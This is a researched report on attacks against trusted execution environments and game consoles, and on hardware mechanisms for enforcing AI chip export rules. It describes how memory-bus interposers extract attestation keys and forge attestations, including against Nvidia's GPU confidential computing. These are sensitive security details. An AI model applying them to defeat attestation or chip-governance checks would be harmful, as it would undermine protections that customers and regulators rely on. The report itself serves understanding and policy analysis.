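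### Attacks on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used one to watch which addresses an SGX program accessed, as described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues thought this a vast overestimate and set out to show that hobbyists could build one cheaply.

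WireTap attacked SGX servers with DDR4, the older type of server memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the attack to DDR5, the current type. Both use an interposer, a device placed between the memory module and the motherboard. The interposer only reads the data passing through it, so the attackers must also control the operating system, which lets them place the victim's data on the module they are watching and pause the program at useful moments.

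The attackers targeted the protected program that holds Intel's signing key for each processor. To make an ECDSA signature, this program multiplies a curve point by a secret nonce. It processes the nonce a few bits at a time, looking up each group in a table it has just written to memory. With four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit nonce takes 64 lookups. The attackers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program wrote the table. Because the encryption is deterministic, they could recognise each entry when the program read it back, and so learn the nonce. They then computed the private key from a single signature, using the formula for *d* that exposed Sony's signing keys.

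Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest servers. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists attestation keys from both AMD and Intel chips, but the researchers describe taking one only from Intel's. Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, where a bus attack can reach it.

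Other interposers redirect the processor's memory accesses. The method began with BadRAM, in which researchers used $10 of equipment to alter the configuration chip on a memory module. The chip is a 30-year-old technology that manufacturers often implement carelessly, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. The altered module reported a false size, so two addresses led to the same memory location. Intel and AMD responded by checking for this at start-up. Battering RAM, published in September 2025, passed the check by redirecting addresses only once the machine was running. Its interposer board cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team worked.

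Battering RAM worked only on DDR4. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a board for DDR5 that drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. When TDX's firmware tries to clear a new page table, for instance, the attacker can drop those writes and keep a table he has prepared. His own virtual machine can then reach any memory in the server. Hotz had used a similar idea on the PlayStation 3, disturbing the memory bus so that Linux kept access that the hypervisor treated as removed.

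With this access, the researchers switched another customer's protected machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original setting. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that an optional, stronger mode of TDX prevents this result. DDRop contradicts *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which stated a month earlier that TDX hardware detects replayed memory.

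| Attack | Products | Device cost | What the attackers obtained | Fix for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | about $50 | SGX memory in readable form, false SEV-SNP attestations | none |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX servers with DDR4 | about $1,000 | SGX attestation key | none |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, a program's signing keys on AMD | none |
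| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 | $159 | other customers' data and false attestations under TDX | partial, through TDX's stronger mode |

All four attacks require control of the server's software and physical access to install the board. The DDRop figure excludes assembly and the cost of developing the attack, which was surely much higher. But the DDRop designs are public, so later attackers do not have to pay for that development.

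A software update cannot add counters to the encryption circuit, and Intel told Chuang's team that microcode could not fix the problem. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TDX uses the same kind of encryption.

### How one key vouches for any machine

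A customer who rents a distant server can't inspect it. He sees only a signed report and a certificate showing that Intel or AMD made the chip that signed it. Suppose an attacker has extracted the key from one genuine, fully updated Xeon:

1. The customer sends a random challenge and asks the attacker's server which program it is running.
2. On an ordinary computer with no protection switched on, the attacker writes a report that contains the challenge and the hash of the program the customer wants.
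3. He signs it with a new attestation key, which he has certified with the stolen one.
4. The customer finds a valid chain of signatures leading to Intel, and sends his data.

Giving every processor its own key does not prevent this. If a service accepts any of a million genuine processors, an attacker needs the key of only one, which can be a processor he owns. Intel can revoke the key only if it learns of the theft, a danger that Palladium's designers had foreseen.

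The same attack undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends protection from the processor to the GPU that runs an AI model. The customer receives two reports, one from the Intel processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the first and obtained the second from a genuine GPU in another computer. This let them run AI workloads with no protection while passing both checks. The attack worked because the customer relies on protected software on the Intel side to confirm which GPU it is connected to, and the attackers had replaced that software. They did not extract a key from the GPU or read its memory.

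*CloakLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GPUs in confidential computing mode control access to their own memory but do not encrypt it, because encryption would slow every step of a model's work too much. That memory sits in the same package as the GPU, where the kind of interposer used on servers does not fit. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models to outsiders, relies on TDX and Nvidia's H100. It excludes attacks that use memory interposers or swapped GPUs, so its proofs depend on the server being physically secure.

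### The makers' exclusion

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). After Battering RAM, Intel had also urged customers to protect their machines physically, SecurityWeek reported in *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*.

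This answer is fair for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers or other tenants, because an intruder who has taken over the provider's software from abroad can't insert a circuit board. It is inadequate for customers who bought the technology to avoid having to trust the provider. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, observed that physical access is exactly what these products should withstand.

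Several services rely on trusted hardware to resist physical attacks, although its makers exclude such attacks from the protection they offer. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, uses TDX so that participants need not trust whoever runs a server. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Many blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation, so an attacker can tamper with a machine at home. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that even in a large data centre, a technician, a supplier or a government with a court order could gain physical access to the server.

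Before these bus attacks, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had urged makers to account for physical access and pointed out that attestation does not identify who hosts a machine. Makers have begun to address the second problem. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a special signing key, and Intel lets owners sign a list of their processors. Sakurai proposes a version for all the main TEEs, which adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. A key that an attacker extracts from their own processor then fails the check, because its certificate carries that processor's number, which is not on the list.

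Such lists could also help with a flaw reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Researchers showed that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a sound one, and that none of seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw affected WhatsApp's system for processing private messages, among others. But with a list of trusted owners, the customer must trust the owner again, so the list offers no protection if the owner is the adversary.

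AMD's system also failed in 2026 against attacks that AMD does not exclude. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using only software to extract the root secret from which one generation of AMD's server processors derives its attestation keys. AMD ties those keys to firmware versions so that customers can reject machines with outdated firmware, but someone with the root secret can calculate the keys for newer versions too. An update can fix the flaw, but it does not change the secret already in the chip's fuses. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect the security processor's memory accesses to a device it controls, so that essential protections never take effect. The hypervisor can then read customers' memory and forge attestations. *SKYFALL*, due at a 2027 conference, recovers protected data from traces in the processor's cache.

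### Modules that have held better

Some hardware protects secrets from the person who holds it. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which are small, heavily protected computers. The US and Canadian standard FIPS 140 grades these modules from Level 1 to Level 4. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. At Level 3, the module must erase its secrets when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

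To protect the 4758, which reached the top level in 1998, IBM wrapped the whole circuit board, memory included, in a mesh of fine conductors and set it in resin. A battery powers the sensors even when the machine is off, and the module erases its keys if a conductor breaks. Apparently nobody has published a way through the enclosure. But in 2001 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge extracted bank keys from a 4758 using a $995 circuit board and a flaw in the commands that IBM's banking software accepted. IBM corrected the software.

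Smart cards have no battery, so they must rely on the chip's own defences. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, laboratories attack the card and score each successful method by the time, skill, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it took. For the highest resistance rating, every practical attack must score at least 31 points. The certificate therefore means that known attacks require substantial resources, which is consistent with what Infineon said about Tarnovsky.

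Certification has been less effective at finding mathematical mistakes. Chips with the ROCA flaw had Common Criteria and FIPS certificates, and the faulty STMicroelectronics TPM had a Common Criteria certificate. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab showed that Infineon's chips leaked information about their ECDSA nonces through faint radio emissions. This let him copy a YubiKey, a device for logging in securely, with equipment that cost about 11,000 euros. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. However, an attacker had to take the YubiKey and open it, and obtained only that device's keys.

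Resin, protective enclosures and glitch detectors are hard to use on a large processor. A smart card chip covers a few square millimetres, uses very little power and keeps its memory on the same piece of silicon. Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimetres and uses up to 700 watts. Resin would trap that heat, and an enclosure around the server would need openings for cooling, power and network cables, each needing its own protection. The chip also draws more than 700 amperes at under one volt, and that current changes abruptly as the chip works. A detector sensitive enough to catch every glitch could also be triggered by normal operation and erase the keys of a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars.

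Amir reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (November 2026) that AMD was adding protection for the back of the silicon in its Versal Gen 2 chips. This presumably helps against laser attacks like Plin's, but not against bus attacks, which do not touch the silicon.

A maker could also put the attestation key in a small certified chip next to the processor. This would have kept TEE.fail's attackers from reading Intel's key off the memory bus, but it would not have stopped DDRop, which forged attestations without stealing a key. The DDRop researchers started a virtual machine with their own program, replaced the recorded hash in memory with that of a trusted program, and let Intel's firmware sign the false report.

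## How long consoles held and what each break gave

Laboratories score smart cards by the resources an attack takes, but nobody scores consoles this way. People usually judge a console's security by the time from its launch to the first successful attack. That time depends on both the strength of the hardware and how badly people wanted to break it, and it doesn't show what another owner would then need to repeat the attack.

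### Fail0verflow's table

Bushing and other members of fail0verflow showed a table of 13 devices in the December 2010 talk that revealed Sony's signing error. Homebrew is software that hobbyists write for such devices.

| Device | Year | Time to first break | Hackers' aim | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux | free pay TV |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
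| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months | Linux | none |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | homebrew, piracy | piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux | piracy |
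| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | homebrew, use with other phone networks | piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | homebrew | piracy |

The group put a question mark for the thirteenth device, the PlayStation 2. Apart from the PlayStation 3, every device with a known time was hacked within a year.

Fail0verflow argued that people who wanted Linux or homebrew did most of the difficult work, and pirates then used the results. The PlayStation 3 came with a Linux option, so these people did not try to break it. Sony dropped the option from the slim model of September 2009. The console's security lasted about 12 months from then, no longer than that of the Xbox 360 or the GameCube.

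The answer depends heavily on which dates one picks. The table below gives the time in months, to the nearest month.

| Counting from | Hotz's hypervisor attack, January 2010 | PSJailbreak dongle, August 2010 | Signing keys, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2006 | 38 | 45 | 50 |
| Slim model without Linux, September 2009 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| Removal from older models, April 2010 | already done | 5 | 9 |

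Owners who already had Linux kept it when the slim model came out. Sony removed it from their consoles in April 2010. That removal is a more plausible source of grievance than the slim model, but Hotz had already attacked the hypervisor by then. He ran his attack from Linux on an older console, so the Linux option helped him attack the system even though it also removed a motive for doing so.

Fail0verflow's 12-month count for the PlayStation 3 ends with PSJailbreak, a commercial dongle that people bought mainly to play copied games. The PlayStation 3 is also the only device in the table with piracy among the hackers' aims. Sony had never offered pirates anything, so the console was closed to them from 2006. They took almost four years to break it, which suggests that they needed the hobbyists' help.

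Other changes at about the same time could also have brought more attackers to the PlayStation 3 in 2010. The slim model cost $299, while the first models had cost $499 and $599, so more people owned one. The members of fail0verflow had spent the earlier years working on the Wii. No other device in the table gained and then lost official Linux, so there is no similar case to compare with the PlayStation 3. The GameCube and the Xbox came out in the same year, both without official Linux, yet one lasted three times as long as the other.

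A weaker form of the argument does hold. If the most capable attackers were busy elsewhere, four years without a break is poor evidence that the console could resist attack for that long.

How long other devices held also depends on which break is counted. Fail0verflow's timeline shows that hackers modified the Xbox 360's disc drive to play copied games before the software attack that seems to mark the end of the 12 months. On the Switch 2, a researcher displayed his own graphics around launch day, but more than a year passed before anyone published a way to control the system's privileged programs.

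### Consoles since 2013

Sony released the PlayStation 4 in November 2013 with no Linux option. Fail0verflow showed Linux running on it about 25 months later, in December 2015, using a kernel flaw that Sony could fix with an update. In Help Net Security's *Inside console security*, the researchers Specter and ChendoChap explain that control of the kernel was enough because the kernel handled communication with the console's security processor, and an attacker could alter that part of the kernel.

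A kernel exploit gives an attacker much less on the PlayStation 5, which Sony released in November 2020, than on the PlayStation 4. A hypervisor rejects changes to the kernel's code, and the processor can execute that code but programs can't read it. Specter published a kernel exploit for the PlayStation 5 in October 2022, 23 months after its release, which was almost as quick as on the PlayStation 4.

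In late September 2026 hackers released a software attack called Relapse. It took less than a minute to run, and most PlayStation 5s then in shops had vulnerable firmware, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). Owners were apparently already using it to play copies of *Marvel's Wolverine*, a game two weeks old. Matteo (2026) reported in *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* that a second attack, in October, gave control of the hypervisor on firmware up to 13.60. Earlier hypervisor attacks had worked only on very old firmware.

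Sony fixed the hypervisor flaw in version 14.10. Campbell (2026) reports in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* that on 20 October a video appeared to show a kernel exploit on the latest firmware. By 3 December Sony had issued four updates in six weeks (VGC, *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks*, 2026).

Hackers may also have the keys in the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reported that someone had allegedly published them at the end of 2025, and that Sony could change them only in chips it had not yet made. TechSpot mentioned "multiple reputable sources", but both articles relied on the same blog, The CyberSec Guru.

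Even if the leak is genuine, it probably does not break the root of trust. The keys would let people decrypt the console's first loader and look for mistakes in it. To run their own loader, they would also need Sony's private signing key, which no console should contain. Hackers obtained the PlayStation 3's signing key only because Sony had reused nonces. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied on software flaws that Sony could repair, which hackers would hardly have needed if they could sign their own loader.

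Nintendo released the Switch 2 in June 2025. In October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid published what he believed was the first attack to give control of its privileged system programs. *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026) reports that the attack took about two weeks of substantial effort with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He wired up a Switch and a Switch 2 so that the agent could press their buttons, see their screens and restart them after a crash. When he asked the agent to attack the web browser, it did not manage the first stage alone, and he chose the route that worked.

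Hajhamid's attack on the Switch 2 depended on the broken root of trust in the first Switch. Nintendo had replaced the faulty chip, but the Switch 2 still runs games made for the first Switch, and hackers can decrypt and read those games. Hajhamid's agent found a flaw in one of them and used the old console, which had weaker defences, to develop the attack. He also used the old system's code as a guide to the new system's code, which he could not read.

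Nintendo appears to have withdrawn the game from its shop, and system software 23.5.0 reportedly closed the hole on 10 November, about three weeks after the attack became public (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). Doolan wrote that the attack is lost at power-off because it is "software-only". That isn't quite right, since the Switch's boot ROM attack also had to be repeated at each start, while a software attack on the PlayStation 3 survived in the console's flash memory.

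The Xbox One lasted longest. Gaasedelen's attack on its boot ROM came in 2026, more than 12 years after launch. In 2024 a hacker known as carrot_c4k3 had published a kernel exploit for it and for the Xbox Series X and S, released in 2020. That exploit reached only the virtual machine that runs apps, not the one that runs games, and an update fixed it. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly broken the boot ROM of the Series consoles or the Switch 2.

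### Breaks that nobody published

These are publication dates, and a break may be discovered long before it is published. In November 2021, a year after the PlayStation 5's launch, fail0verflow claimed to have the console's root keys, as Schneier noted at the time, but did not release them. If the 2025 leak was genuine, at least one group had probably held similar keys for four years.

Console makers pay for private reports of flaws so that they learn of them first. In 2026 a hacker called Jordy reported two PlayStation 5 flaws to HackerOne, a company that handles such payments. According to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026), HackerOne replied that someone else had already reported them, so Jordy would get no payment, and Jordy then announced that the attack would soon be public. Sony therefore already had a private warning, but Jordy had no financial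 reason to stay quiet.

The time to a public break is the longest the secret can have lasted. It is a reasonable guide to when piracy could begin, because pirates need a method that other people can use. It is a much weaker guide to when someone could exploit a flaw privately.

### The first console and the next one

The table compares the main attack on each console. Repair means restoring the security of consoles already sold.

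| Attack | What the first success took | What each further console takes | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, 2002 | graduate-level electronics, a $50 board and a programmable chip | a modchip, soldered at first and later fitted in minutes | none for the boot ROM | class break, shared secret key, no signing key |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | expert software analysis, then arithmetic | a file on a memory stick, on older firmware | partial | class break and signing keys |
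| Xbox 360, 2011 | expert electronics and glitching | a modchip and soldering | updates failed | a method for each model, no signing key |
| PlayStation 4, 2015 | expert software analysis | a free program, on older firmware | by update | class break on older firmware, no signing key |
| Switch, 2018 | glitching to read the boot ROM, then code analysis | a free program, a cable and a piece of wire | none | class break, no signing key |
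| Xbox One, 2026 | home-made instruments and up to millions of tries | an opened, modified console and hours of automatic tries | none | a method for the 2013 model, no signing key |
| PlayStation 5, 2026 | expert software analysis | a free program and under a minute | by update | class break on older firmware, no signing key |
| Switch 2, 2026 | about two weeks with an AI agent and two consoles | a free program and a game Nintendo has withdrawn | by update | class break on older firmware, no signing key |

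The difficulty of the first attack doesn't reliably predict the damage. Experts used glitching equipment to break both the Switch and the Xbox One, and no update can repair either. But owners who later want to break their own Switch need only a cable, while Xbox One owners must glitch the chip in their own console.

A software flaw that can be patched can hurt a console maker more than a permanent hardware flaw. Relapse, a software exploit, let PlayStation 5 owners play new games while Sony was still selling the console. Gaasedelen's hardware attack came after Microsoft had moved on to other models.

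Timing also determines how many consoles a permanent flaw affects. Nintendo had sold about 17.8 million Switches by the end of March 2018, a few weeks before the boot ROM flaw leaked. Engadget reported 14.8 million, but that was the total for the end of 2017. Nintendo eventually sold more than 150 million, so those early consoles are just over a tenth of the total. The share was larger for the Wii. By the end of 2010, 30 million of 73 million Wiis, or about 41%, had vulnerable boot loaders, according to bushing and colleagues.

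Many owners never use an attack even when it is free. The same slides put the number of Homebrew Channel users at 1 million, or about 1.4% of all Wiis. The channel was the group's free menu for running unofficial programs on the Wii. The figure leaves out people who used only modchips or other programs, so it is not an estimate of piracy.

### Motive and developer mode

Steil thought Microsoft had made the first Xbox a bigger target by using the same security to keep out Linux users, hobbyists and pirates. He pointed out that it was hacked before the PlayStation 2 and the GameCube, and that hackers found more ways around its security. But he allowed that it might have had the weakest security of the three. According to TechSpot, the same kinds of users turned to Relapse on the PlayStation 5 in 2026 to run other operating systems, their own programs and pirated games.

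Microsoft separated these groups on the Xbox One. From 2016 an owner could pay a registration fee of about $19 to switch an ordinary console to developer mode, which runs the owner's own programs but isolates them from the games Microsoft sells. Hobbyists used it for emulators, which imitate older consoles. Microsoft also began releasing its own new games for Windows, so someone who wanted to modify or copy them could do it on a PC instead.

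The Xbox One's design or its lower sales explains the early part of its 12 years better than these policies do. The PlayStation 4 came out in the same month with a similar AMD processor but no developer mode, and fail0verflow had Linux running on it by the end of 2015. The Xbox One's developer mode had not opened by then, though Microsoft had promised it in 2013, which may have persuaded some hobbyists to wait. The Xbox One's design did not depend on a single kernel, and the PlayStation 4's much higher sales made it a more attractive target.

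Developer mode probably did help in the later years. It satisfied hobbyists who wanted to run software such as emulators and might otherwise have spent months trying to break the console for no money. The table from fail0verflow suggests that such people made most of the early breaks. Developer mode offers nothing to someone who wants free games or the chip's secrets, or to someone drawn by the challenge, like Gaasedelen, who took on the boot ROM because others thought breaking it was impossible.

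Better engineering can also delay a break when the motive for hacking stays the same. Apple still does not let iPhone owners run whatever they like, but the first public jailbreak of iOS 26 came in 2026 after 326 days, according to a TechSpot headline, compared with 11 days for the iPhone in fail0verflow's table. Specter and ChendoChap told Help Net Security that the iPhone might now be the hardest target anywhere, largely because its layers of protection keep working after an attacker has taken over the kernel.

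### Bans, updates and new models

After an attack succeeds, the maker still controls its own servers. In late 2009 Microsoft banned Xbox 360s with altered disc drives from its online service, and press estimates of the number banned ran as high as a million. A ban works best if the owner can't give the console a new identity. Nintendo puts a different certificate in each Switch, signed with a key that the company keeps. An owner who controls the whole console can read its certificate but can't make another that the servers will accept, so after a ban the owner has to buy another console. But on the PlayStation 3, some owners got around bans by copying another console's identity number.

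Giving each Switch its own key did not stop the USB attack, but it made banning effective because the chip identified the console. Nintendo still had to provide everything else that banning required, including servers that customers wanted to use and a way to detect pirated games.

Sony has used access to its network to make owners install updates. According to SecurityDog's *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?* (2026), a PlayStation 5 on version 14.00 could apparently no longer sign in in October 2026 and needed 14.10, though Sony had not confirmed this. The article gave 14.00 as the last version the new attacks worked on, whereas TechSpot had excluded that version. An owner who refused the update would lose online play and the shop, and some downloaded games might not start because the console could not check their licences. Lenta.ru's *Sony начала блокировать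 консоли PlayStation 5* (2026) relayed a report that Sony had banned one user's hacked console.

New games create similar pressure because some require the latest firmware, even when bought on disc. *PS5's War Against Jailbreaks Triggers Fresh Wave of Criticism* (Barker, 2026) described the new complaints this brought Sony in October. Barker pointed out that this requirement had been normal since the PlayStation 3 and that discs often include the update. He blamed the pirates, but expected frequent updates to make the console less convenient for everyone else.

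Someone who uses a PlayStation 5 as a Linux computer, or plays only older games offline, can refuse every update. Sony's pressure to update works because most owners will want the next big game, so Sony has to ensure that such games keep coming out.

Hardware changes in Nintendo's later Switches and Microsoft's last Xbox 360 closed the known holes, but they didn't fix consoles already sold, so anyone who wanted a vulnerable one could look for it used. The changes became important for Nintendo only because most Switch sales were still to come.

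### Lawsuits and prosecutions

In January 2011, days after Hotz published the PlayStation 3 key, Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow under US laws against computer fraud and breaking copy protection. A federal judge in San Francisco ordered Hotz to stop distributing the key and to hand over his equipment. Hotz settled with Sony at the end of March and accepted a permanent ban on attacking its products.

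The order could not remove the key from the internet, where copies were widespread, and in February the Twitter account of a character in Sony's advertisements repeated it by mistake. Because of the case, fail0verflow dropped its planned attack on the last secure loader, but someone else had that loader's key by October 2012. The lawsuit may therefore have gained Sony some time, though it also provoked the hacker collective Anonymous to attack the company's websites.

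In 2020, US prosecutors charged three men from Team Xecuter, the group that sold Switch modchips. One of them, Gary Bowser, a Canadian arrested in the Dominican Republic, was sentenced in February 2022 to 40 months in prison. He also had to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and agreed to pay another $10 million in a civil case. His two co-defendants had not stood trial in the United States when he went to prison. Other sellers copied the modchips.

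A business that sells console hacks is easier to stop through the courts than a free program. Team Xecuter had to advertise, take payments and ship goods, which left evidence and gave the authorities an operation to shut down. The free program for the Switch's USB attack had no sales to stop. Courts also need a defendant they can reach. Sony had one in Hotz, a US resident who published under a well-known name.

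A console maker can respond to a break with bans, updates or lawsuits only after it learns of the break. Sony learned from fail0verflow's own announcement in 2021 that the group might have the PlayStation 5's keys. If the group had kept quiet and used the keys only on consoles that never went online, Sony would have had nobody to ban or sue and no reason to change the chip.

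## What the record implies for rules enforced in AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes a great many specialised chips, and a few companies design and make nearly all of them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider these chips a promising place to enforce rules about AI, because nobody can copy and transmit a chip as they can data or an algorithm. They examine several hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI chips to report on, limit or license how the chips are used.

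The most immediate purpose of enforcing rules in AI chips is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken chips there anyway. Later, states that distrust each other might use the same mechanisms to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In both cases, the chip would have to enforce a rule against whoever holds it, as a console does.

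### Checking where a chip is

A regulator can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs the challenge with its own key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time *t* limits how far away the chip can be:

*d* ≤ *c*·*t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km from the landmark. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. The holder can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

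Someone who extracted the chip's key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer location checks on behalf of a chip in Beijing. Physics limits how far away the replying computer can be, but showing that the reply came from the chip depends on the root of trust.

A location check also can't show who is using the chip. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, committee chairman Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass a landmark's location check because they are where they should be.

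### Licences that run out

A chip could also refuse to work without a current licence. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing, since the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator. A simple version would work like this:

1. The chip generates a random challenge, and the holder sends it to the regulator with the chip's identity number.
2. The regulator signs a licence that contains the challenge, the identity number and an allowance of calculations.
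3. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is in its ROM, and accepts the allowance.
4. Each calculation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The challenge prevents the holder from using one licence twice. Because the chip counts calculations, it does not need a tamper-proof clock. Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10^15 calculations per second, so a licence for a month of continuous use would allow about 2.6 × 10^21.

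*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that spreads this check over up to 10,000 small circuits on one chip. Each circuit verifies licences independently and controls logic that the chip needs. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many of these circuits, but they would have no protective case around them.

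In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), Petrie proposed a cheaper version that would add the check to existing chips through a firmware update. The chips would have to verify their firmware, reject old versions and have secure memory for a counter. Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat the design. Old firmware would also be an obvious target, as it was on the PlayStation 3.

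### Reports on training runs

Some rules depend on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order required reports above 10^26 until the government revoked it in January 2025. Regulators have had to rely on the developers' own figures. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had an independent technical way to check them.

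With attestation, each chip could sign a statement of the program it ran and the number of operations it performed, and a server could combine the statements from thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues hope that these statements could also cover the training data and methods without revealing a company's secrets. They also suggest encrypting the links between chips, which would show how many chips were working together and could limit that number.

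The H100 chip already has counters that track its operations. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have suggested adapting these counters and adding a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile chip holder, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

### A second processor in a sealed case

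The most ambitious proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and inspect all instructions and data going in or out. It could then count operations and enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that outsiders can examine the root of trust.

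Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered circuits, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much the inspection would slow the chip. The enclosure would also have to let out the processor's heat.

| Mechanism | What the chip needs | What the holder gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | a secret key of its own | a false location |
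| Expiring licence | the regulator's public key, random numbers and a counter that he can't reset | unlimited use |
| Training report | a signing key and meters that he can't alter | a false report |
| flexHEG | a second processor, an enclosure and control of all data going in and out | any of these |

Apart from location checks, these mechanisms are years away, and the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Aarne and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them fully. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that a few companies may no longer dominate chipmaking by then, which would make it harder to put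 the mechanisms in every chip.

### The Chip Security Act

As of mid-November 2026, US law required none of these functions, but Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. Before the bill's introduction, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill that eight lawmakers introduced in May 2025 concerned the chips' location.

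The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By November, negotiators were considering including it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The final text was due in December.

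*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes the committee's text at length. Within a year of the Act's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of verifying whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. The department could choose from software, hardware and physical methods, so regular audits of the buyer's site might be enough. It would have up to two years from the Act's passage to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. An earlier version set a 180-day deadline for the basic mechanisms and obliged the department to require the stronger ones, whereas the revised text only permits it to do so.

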